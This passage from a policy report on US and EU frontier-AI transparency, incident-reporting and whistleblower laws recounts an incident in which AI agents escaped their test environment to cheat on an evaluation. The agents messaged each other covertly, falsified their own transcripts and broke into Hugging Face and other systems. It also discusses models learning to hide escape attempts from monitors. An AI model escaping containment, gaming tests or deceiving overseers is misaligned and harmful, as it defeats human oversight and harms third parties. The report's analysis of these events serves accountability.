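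Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. The auditor can see unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the company. The auditor checks whether the company published its framework and reports and did what it had promised. Because the auditor does not have to judge whether the models are safe, a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

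*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices that will shape California's system for years. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later decisions. The value-of-information example measured this same benefit, which depends on whether companies disclose the facts that would change those decisions.

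### Released products or research inside the company

People with the product view mostly want companies to disclose how models are used after release, while people with the agent view want companies to disclose what they do with models before release.

The timing of the reports required by the state laws fits the product view more closely. A company must publish a report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. It does not have to publish one for a model that only its own staff use, however capable the model is. The European model report is also due when a company puts a model on the market, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before then.

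The confidential summaries are the main concession to the agent view. They could reveal, for example, that a company's own tests suggest a model might evade its monitoring. But a company only has to summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines by deaths, injuries and property damage. It doesn't have to say how much of its research is done by AI, or how far its best internal model is ahead of its best public one, though these facts would best reveal the start of an intelligence explosion.

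Some of this information is already public because a company chose to publish it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), discusses the report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. Anthropic's report covered an unreleased system, "Model 2", that scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% and 50.3% for two earlier models. The report described the situation as of 15 July, and Mowshowitz thought that a month's delay, which would have seemed fine a year earlier, had become rather long. By that reasoning, a quarterly summary could be out of date by the time it reaches officials.

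People who hold the product view don't get the disclosure they most want either. Companies must list a model's intended uses, but none of the three state laws requires them to report how people actually use it. A company could comply fully without revealing how many people rely on its model for medical advice, or how often that advice is wrong.

A law could require both kinds of disclosure. Most of the disagreement is about whether the benefits of disclosure justify the burden on companies. Reports on internal research reveal more of a company's secrets, and someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is very unlikely may doubt that they are worth it. That doubt has weakened on the product side since Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put the measurement of recursive self-improvement at the top of their research agenda. Ziosi's report also names recursive self-improvement as a problem that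 California will have to address beyond SB 53.

### What the 10^26 threshold misses

A compute threshold is attractive because a company can estimate how much computing power a model will need before training starts. It also spares small developers, who cannot afford that much computing power. But the threshold is useful only if the most capable models take the most computing power to train.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that some of these models had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

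The state laws may still cover Anthropic. A developer counts as a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeds the threshold, and the word "most" suggests that at least one Claude model did. The developer remains covered even if all its later models are smaller, because the definition includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model.

The individual duties are narrower than this definition. The framework, the release reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk apply only to the developer's frontier models. A covered company that releases a new model below the frontier threshold therefore does not have to publish a report on it, even if it is the best model in the world. Any report it does publish is voluntary. If that report played down a catastrophic risk from the model, the ban on false statements would not apply, although general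 laws against deception might.

The counting method closes part of the gap because the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as well as the original training run. If a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the finished model has used 1.1 × 10^26 and is covered, though neither stage would have reached the threshold alone. The definition does not mention the computing power that another model uses to generate training data, so a company could perhaps move some of the work there and stay below the threshold.

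Efficiency gains make the problem worse over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year (a hypothetical rate), a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 next year and about 3.3 × 10^25 the year after. Within two years, a model below the threshold could have a dangerous ability that only models above it have today.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations now, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 would be well behind the frontier. The law could therefore miss a very efficient leading model while requiring reports on dozens of ordinary ones. Kaplan's remark about public estimates is a reason to treat these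 counts with caution, since outsiders usually have to guess how much computing power a company has used.

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, so a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's rules but not the American laws. The European AI Office can also exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. This makes the rules harder for companies to predict, but lets the Office respond to a small, unusually capable model without new legislation. A US executive order similarly let the director of the National Security Agency set the threshold for a voluntary federal scheme.

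### Revenue and spending thresholds

Revenue is easier to verify than computing power, because companies already report it to tax authorities and often to investors. A revenue threshold also places the heavier duties on companies that can afford them. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits during the passage of SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

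But a laboratory can do dangerous research for years on investors' money without earning revenue. This matters more to the agent view than to the product view, since a company with no products has few users to harm. Counting affiliates' revenue helps only when a rich parent company owns the laboratory.

A threshold based on spending would cover such a laboratory. New York's legislature chose one in 2025. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025) describes the bill as covering models that cost more than $100 million to train or exceed a certain amount of computing power. The 2026 amendments replaced that threshold with California's definitions. The cost of a single training run has the same weakness as a count of operations, because both fall as methods improve. DeepSeek showed this by training a model cheaply. A company's total yearly spending on AI research is a steadier sign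 of its ambitions, but regulators would have to decide which salaries, chips and failed experiments to include.

The next table applies the rules to four invented companies. The last column assumes a threshold of $1 billion a year in AI research spending, which none of the four regimes uses.

| Invented company | Three state laws | EU rules | Spending threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion revenue, $5 billion research; older model at 2 × 10^26, better new model at 7 × 10^25 | Full duties for the older model, no report on the better one | Both models covered | Covered |
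| $10 billion revenue, $3 billion research; best model at 8 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| $50 million revenue, $2 billion research; released model at 3 × 10^26 | Basic report and incident reporting, no framework | Covered | Covered |
| No revenue, $2 billion research; unreleased model at 3 × 10^26 | Incident reporting, but no framework, model report or internal-use summary | Probably not covered before release | Covered |

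The final row is close to the case that most worries people with the agent view. A spending threshold would identify the company but would be of little use unless the law also required disclosure about unreleased models. A combined rule could cover any developer that exceeds at least one of several thresholds, and apply its duties to that developer's most capable models, whatever their size. Such a rule would be harder to draft because someone would have to decide which models are most capable.

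By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the criteria, which include whether a company can tell early if the law covers it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied early, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. A capability test may do badly on all three criteria, since nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. Revenue does well on all three but is a poor measure of danger. The legislature would have to pass any change.

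### How complete and accurate disclosure has been

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides the broadest evidence on how much companies disclose. Academic researchers, including Bommasani and Kapoor, give each company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use after release.

In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. Part of the decline may come from changes to the test, because the team introduced new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Still, the low average shows that voluntary disclosure leaves large gaps, and IBM's score shows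 that a company can disclose much more if it wants to.

These scores predate SB 53, so they provide a baseline but do not measure the law's effects. The law will probably fill only some of the gaps they show, because it does not require companies to disclose their training data, the exact computing power they used, or their models' effects on users. A company could therefore comply fully and still score poorly on the index.

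The index counts disclosures but does not check whether they are true, which is much harder. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) shows what a serious check involves. It examines what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic gave the reviewers a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR found that the report relied substantially on evidence that is not public, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers with only the published report could not have checked its conclusions. Anthropic cooperated voluntarily, and even the Illinois audits will not have to examine the substance of such claims.

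Enforcement has begun in California, though perhaps not as SB 53's drafters expected. In August 2026 the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that he served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, while his department continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with California law. On 15 November he sued the company. According to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

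Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53, the state's transparency law, did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks this was a mistake. If the state's allegations are right, the danger arose while OpenAI was developing and testing its models, so a report on the day of release would have come too late to warn anyone. This supports the agent side's demand for information about internal work, but the remedy so far has been the product side's usual one, a lawsuit by an existing authority against a company.

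California's first public summary of critical safety incidents is due after 1 January 2027. It will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so readers will not be able to compare a named company's public reports with what it told the state. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. For the next year or two, court cases, employees and voluntary outside reviews will probably provide better evidence of whether companies' public reports are accurate.

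### Objections to mandatory disclosure

Companies complain that these laws create paperwork, and three states with three agencies create more of it than a single national rule would. But the extra burden is smaller than it looks, because the states use nearly identical definitions and a company can write one framework for all of them and reuse its system card. New York and Illinois also require registration statements and charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. These costs are probably modest for a company with over $500 million in revenue, though Illinois's audits could be expensive if developers have to pay for auditors to learn a new field.

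A more serious complaint is that paperwork may replace safety work. A company can hire people to write careful documents while its engineers carry on as before. The duty to follow the framework reduces this danger, since a false description can lead to a fine, but does not remove it, because the company also writes the standard the state will judge it by. More detailed rules from New York's regulator might help, but they could also keep today's practices in place after changes in the technology have made them outdated.

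The laws let a company redact published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The weakness is that no one in California routinely checks whether a redaction was necessary. Illinois's auditors will see the unredacted documents, which seems a reasonable compromise between publishing trade secrets and relying on a company's own claim that something is secret.

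In the United States, transparency requirements also face a constitutional objection because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been fairly tolerant of rules that make businesses disclose uncontroversial facts about what they sell. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and misinformation, because this made them express views on contested subjects.

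A developer could argue that SB 53 does something similar. The law requires plain facts such as a release date, but it also requires statements about how a model might escape human control, which depend on a disputed theory of AI. A company that regards this risk as science fiction must still publish its approach to it. California can reply that the company chooses its own thresholds and methods, summarises only assessments it has made itself, and sends the most sensitive ones to the state in confidence. That reply is stronger for reports of test results than for broad statements about risk. Legislators who want their law to survive in court therefore have a reason to ask for measurements and records of what a company did, and to ask for fewer opinions about what AI might become.

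## Incident reporting

A safety framework describes what a company plans to do, and a system card describes what the company found before release. Incident reports record what went wrong in practice. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count as incidents both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. They argue that checks before release will never catch everything, because models can show unexpected abilities afterwards and because complex systems eventually fail.

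### The parts of a reporting system

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. Their framework has seven dimensions, such as who submits reports, whether the law compels them to, and who learns the reporter's identity. The AI laws are easier to compare by following a single report through six parts of a system:

- Trigger: the definition of the events that someone has to report.
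- Clock: how long they have, and when the time starts to run.
- Contents: what they have to include.
- Recipient: who receives the report.
- Investigation: whether anyone can find out more than the reporter chose to reveal.
- Feedback: how the lessons reach people who could prevent a repetition.

An incident reporting system can fail if its warnings don't reach everyone who needs them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. The crew reported it and United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn the pilots of other airlines.

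Who can report also matters. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife were reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports, and added details to another 7% that someone else had already filed. Knowledge of AI failures is probably at least as scattered, since a developer, a business customer, a user and a victim may each see a different part of the same event.

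### Reports for learning and reports for accountability

Governments collect incident reports for learning and accountability. Learning means finding out why something failed so that others can avoid it. Accountability means establishing who was responsible and making them correct the fault or face a penalty. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both purposes, because the two call for opposite designs. People describe their own mistakes more freely if they expect no punishment, while a regulator that wants to punish needs names and evidence.

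After the TWA crash, the FAA set up a reporting programme for near misses, but pilots hesitated to report their errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. The FAA now also runs at least eight voluntary programmes of its own for different groups of aviation workers.

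The AI laws mostly use one channel for both purposes. California keeps incident reports out of public records, which encourages candour, but the state that receives them can also sue the company. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That is weaker than aviation's promise, because the Commission can still use the facts in the report.

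A full amnesty would be harder to justify for AI companies than for pilots, because a pilot usually gains nothing from an error, while a company may have saved money or time by taking the risk. Separate reporting channels would partly solve this problem. Engineers could report near misses in confidence to a body that only studies them, while the company would remain liable for serious harm and for hiding it.

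### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced the safeguards that restrict such work in its public products, and it ran the models in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. Without any human directing them to, the models escaped this environment, communicated through unauthorised channels, compromised part of OpenAI's research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they were mainly trying to cheat on their test by finding the answers.

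An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release drove most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, also took part. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* puts the number of agents (copies of the models working on tasks) at about 1,200, of which 700 joined the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had evidence of the problem well before then. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, the security team opened an incident after agents caused an outage, but its leaders did not realise the agents were communicating with one another. They made repairs and the tests resumed. By 11 July, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

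Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring first raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face, when it detected suspicious activity on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI connected this activity to the attack the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face had therefore told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. A system that accepted reports only from developers would have missed this first account.

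OpenAI released the details gradually. Its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026) described a "highly isolated environment" and a pre-release model. A week later OpenAI added that the model was a research prototype. It disclosed the warning signs from May in its full account of 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day. By then Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026).

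### Whether California required a report

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, but only California's law was in force in July. The definition covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or copies them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
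3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the deception category could apply. All of that category's conditions must hold at once, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds room for doubt about each one.

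The models bypassed restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen answers. They may have been deceptive, or they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. There is now stronger evidence of deception, because LawAI reports that some agents successfully falsified the transcripts of their own work, which a developer relies on to see what its models have done.

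The condition about tests is easier to satisfy. The agents were in an evaluation that OpenAI designed to measure their skill at attacking software in a controlled setting, but as far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI did not design it to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.

They consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because a break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. One reasonable reply is that California's definition of catastrophic risk, in Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, mentions cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, both of which happened. OpenAI has also called the incident a "warning shot", which a state lawyer could quote as evidence that the risk had risen. But the statute does not specify how much more likely a catastrophe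 must become for the increase to be "material".

The duty applies only to incidents that involve a frontier model. LawAI notes that public information does not confirm whether the internal research model exceeded the law's compute threshold for frontier models. GPT-5.6 Sol may have exceeded it, but had the smaller role in the incident.

OpenAI therefore had a reasonable argument that it did not have to report, especially in the first days, when it knew least. Arnold and Llerena consider this backwards. A state collects reports to find out whether an event shows deception or increased risk, but the developer has to answer those questions before it is required to report.

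The state would have learned little even from a compulsory report. As LawAI points out, a company in California need only give the date, describe briefly what happened and why the law covers it, and state whether it was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena would also want to know how difficult the environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, how long detection took, and whether the company had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI's voluntary account in August answered several of these questions, including the last, so the public learned more from it than the state would have from a minimal legal report. But a company that publishes more also attracts more criticism than one that keeps quiet, which discourages other companies from doing the same.

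A California executive order directs a state agency to recommend changes to the definition that would cover losses of control like this one. LawAI proposes a list of observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or an autonomous cyberattack, that a company would have to report whether or not they caused harm. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training. LawAI would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, since a company could otherwise avoid reporting them by not looking for them.

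### The European duty

In Europe, OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". LawAI doubts that the Act clearly required this report, so the report may not show that European law succeeded where California's failed.

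The first problem is the definition of a serious incident. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular purpose. They added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared but never adapted the definition. On a literal reading, the break-in was not a serious incident, because Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure and "property" seems to mean physical objects.

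The Commission's guidelines avoid this result by including serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. One of their examples is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that the guidelines cover breaches in which the model is the attacker. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, supports this reading, but neither document binds a court.

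Unreleased models pose a second difficulty, because the Act mainly governs models on the EU market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and ties the reporting duty to market access. LawAI thinks the most natural basis for a report is GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack. The Act covers indirect causes, so Sol's involvement could trigger the duty, and the report would then have to include the internal model. The timing complicates this argument, since Sol was released after the agents had begun to misbehave but before they entered Hugging Face. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report.

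OpenAI's handling of other incidents suggests these doubts matter. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, according to LawAI, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. It eventually filed a report on a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the incident happened in the spring and the Commission would not say when the report arrived.

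Part of the explanation may be that companies have little existing practice to follow. PYMNTS reports that, according to OpenAI, the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by models. But the Commission does not have to rely on written reports alone. By 31 July it was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

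### The FRONTIER bill and near misses

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill that would replace the state reporting rules. The bill keeps the four categories but removes most of the conditions about harm. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The deception category keeps California's wording.

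| | California's law | EU AI Act | FRONTIER bill of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that count without physical harm | Deception that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious cybersecurity breaches on the Commission's reading | Unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, and deception on California's terms |
| Clock | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Without undue delay | 72 hours |
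| Contents | Date, reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, short description | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | Date, reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything that later regulations add |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

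The Hugging Face incident would probably have counted as a loss of control under the bill. A company could dispute this, because the developer of a model that escapes its test environment may still be able to shut it down. A definition that expressly included such escapes would prevent this dispute.

The shorter deadline matters only in some circumstances. According to Counsel Stack's text of the California law, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. The next table is based on the assumptions that both deadlines were already in force, that unauthorised internet access counted as a loss of control, and that OpenAI "discovered" the access on one of three dates.

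| Possible date of discovery | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May, by when a team had seen the unauthorised access | 3 June | 15 June |
| 5 July, when the security team opened an incident | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

If the May observations had triggered the reporting requirement, even the 15-day deadline would have produced a report more than three weeks before agents entered Hugging Face. If discovery came on 5 July, only the 72-hour deadline would have produced one in time. If it came on 20 July, neither would have helped, and OpenAI's public announcement came before both deadlines. What triggers the deadline therefore matters more here than whether it is 3 or 15 days. A very short deadline also forces staff to write a report while they are trying to stop the incident. Arnold and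 Llerena suggest a simple notice at first, followed by a fuller report once the danger has passed.

Trahan's revised version of November 2026 also covers near misses. How much this adds depends on how the law defines a near miss, since a company that tests thousands of agents may see small violations every day. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), another U.S. House bill, defines it as harm that was reasonably likely, would have seriously endangered national security or public safety, and was prevented only by luck, a third party, or a user's lack of skill or intent. Events stopped by the developer's own safeguards would not count.

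Requiring reports only when the safeguards contributed nothing would keep the number of reports down. The Hugging Face incident, in which a third party's security team stopped the attack, would qualify. But the rule would exclude an attack that got through four out of five safeguards, which other developers might urgently want to know about. LawAI would instead ask companies to report near misses and other events that they believe are important to public safety, health or national security. Companies could not claim to have misunderstood this standard, but a company with a relaxed view of risk would report less than a cautious one.

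Near-miss reporting may also affect how companies train their models. A developer that has to report every escape has good reason to build models that do not attempt one. But if it punishes the attempts it detects, it could train a model to try only when it expects nobody to notice. Either result would reduce the number of reports, so officials could not treat a decline as proof of safety.

### Collecting reports and investigating incidents

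Even if a federal office had received a three-line notice in early June that some of OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission, preventing the July attack would have required follow-up questions: how the agents did it, whether they were still doing it, and who in the company knew. The July version of FRONTIER gives the Under Secretary no power to demand documents or testimony about an incident, and California's law does not let the state's emergency office order a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

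In American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of near misses, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. The Board can issue subpoenas, examine wreckage and publish what it believes was the cause. It cannot fine anyone, and American law keeps its conclusions about causes out of lawsuits for damages. The FAA decides separately whether to change the rules or punish someone. Airlines and manufacturers must therefore give evidence to investigators who are not building a case against them.

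The United States tried something similar for computer security with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 and brought together officials and private experts to study major incidents. Its 2024 report on a break-in at Microsoft's email service concluded that the company could have prevented it, and criticised the company's security culture. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and it existed only by executive order. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it while it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telecommunications companies. An AI investigation board could be dissolved just as quickly unless Congress established it in law.

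AI has no such board. It has several incident databases, the best known of which is the AI Incident Database. Since 2020, volunteers and researchers have collected roughly 1,600 incidents there, mostly from news stories submitted by the public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches the web for media reports. These collections show which kinds of failure occur, but they depend on journalists, who write about dramatic cases and those they can discover. A database editor who wants to know why a model failed can only ask the company. Wei and Heim find that the databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident and have little support from industry.

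Existing authorities can investigate some cases. The California Attorney General's lawsuit may establish whether OpenAI broke the law, but it is a poor substitute for a safety investigation, because a company facing a lawsuit has good reason to say as little as possible. The METR and Redwood Research inquiry was closer to the aviation model, since it examined why the models behaved as they did. But it depended on OpenAI's consent, and another company could refuse.

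LawAI proposes letting California's emergency office compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, bring in outside experts and publish the findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. Using these powers would cost more than just collecting reports and would give officials access to valuable trade secrets. People who expect AI incidents to remain small may prefer to reserve full investigations for the worst cases, as governments generally do with transport accidents.

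California can share incident reports with the federal government, the legislature and some state agencies, but not with other developers vulnerable to the same failure. Airlines were in a similar position in 1974. LawAI recommends alerting those developers confidentially. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU can share information with American authorities if the two sides sign a confidentiality agreement.

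### What each side can learn from reports

People with the product view mainly want to know how often AI causes harm in ordinary use. Incident reports can help only if someone also knows how much people use the product and what share of incidents they report. Suppose a regulator receives 200 reports of harmful medical advice one year and 300 the next. If use doubled from 10 million to 20 million consultations, reports fell from 20 to 15 per million. If the share of cases reported also rose from 20% to 40%, the estimated number of harmful cases fell from 1,000 to 750, and the rate fell from 100 to 37.5 per million consultations, even though the regulator received more reports.

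The study of wildlife collisions is valuable because its estimate that 91% of collisions reach the regulator lets analysts correct the totals. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, and the American laws will not supply one because they exclude most everyday harm. Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million AI-assisted fraud, which caused about one fortieth of the damage that California's catastrophic category requires. A single death after bad medical advice would not be reportable in California either, though it could be a serious incident under the European definition.

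People with the agent view can learn from a single event, especially if a model does something that many experts thought models could not or would not do. They also need to hear about events inside companies before anyone is harmed. FRONTIER's loss-of-control category comes closest to covering such events.

They also need rates, but of different things. When OpenAI looked back at a training run that had contributed to the internal model, it found that agents had communicated without permission and probed the limits of their environment more often as training went on. A regulator that saw those trends in June would have had better warning than any single incident could provide. But no single step in a gradual increase is an incident, so a reporting law may never capture the increase. To address this, LawAI proposes a quarterly report on developing risks, with an update within 24 hours if a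 risk rises substantially above the last reported level.

The Hugging Face incident supports parts of both views. OpenAI's account describes ordinary failures of management and security. One team's warning did not reach the people who needed it, and the 898 test tasks OpenAI gave its agents included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed on their message board during the attack. A company can fix such problems with better isolation, better tests and clearer responsibilities, as the product view would suggest.

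The same account shows agents dividing up work, asking one another for help and taking on goals nobody had assigned them. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued anyway. People with the agent view can fairly object that isolation protects only against models that cannot escape it, and that these models escaped again after the security team's repairs. Nearly everything the agents did began with an attempt to pass a test. The evidence shows that a model can cause serious trouble for strangers while pursuing such a narrow goal, but not that the agents wanted power for its own sake.

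## Whistleblower protection

An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission about six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. People outside the company had no way to learn this for themselves. When a company does not release its most capable model, customers cannot complain about it and independent researchers cannot test it, so staff may be the only people who notice a danger.

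Managers do not always act on employees' warnings. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. The same month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A general warning like Coxon's need not reveal confidential information, but an employee who wants officials to check a particular danger usually has to disclose some, and may be fired or sued for doing so.

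### The gap in general whistleblower law

The United States has no general law that protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has instead passed laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing. For AI, the most important existing law is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. It bars employers from retaliating against employees who report a violation of any law to a government agency or inside the company.

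However, much of the risk from AI comes from legal conduct. LawAI imagines a company whose tests show that users could easily trick a model into giving extremely effective help with biological weapons. If the company releases the model anyway and no law forbids it, section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who warns the government. Judges sometimes protect such people on grounds of public policy, but even a lawyer can rarely predict when. Illinois's general whistleblower law is broader and covers any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety.

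The issue became prominent in 2024, when the press revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to agree never to criticise the company or else lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign the agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* by Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026). OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories called ordinary protections "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity" (quoted by LawAI). One of them, Jacob Hilton, credited OpenAI with changing its policy but warned that employees might still fear being fired and sued, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind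 employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

SB 53 has since narrowed the gap by protecting some reports of dangers that break no law and by making a large developer's published safety framework binding. Anyone who reports that such a developer has broken its framework is therefore reporting a violation of law, which section 1102.5 already covers.

### How protection works, step by step

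The table compares California's SB 53 with the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) and the EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. The California column relies mainly on METR's summary, and the federal column relies mainly on *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who work for two groups that support the bill.

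| | California SB 53 | S. 1792 (proposed) | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing or managing risk | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers and others who learn of a breach through their work |
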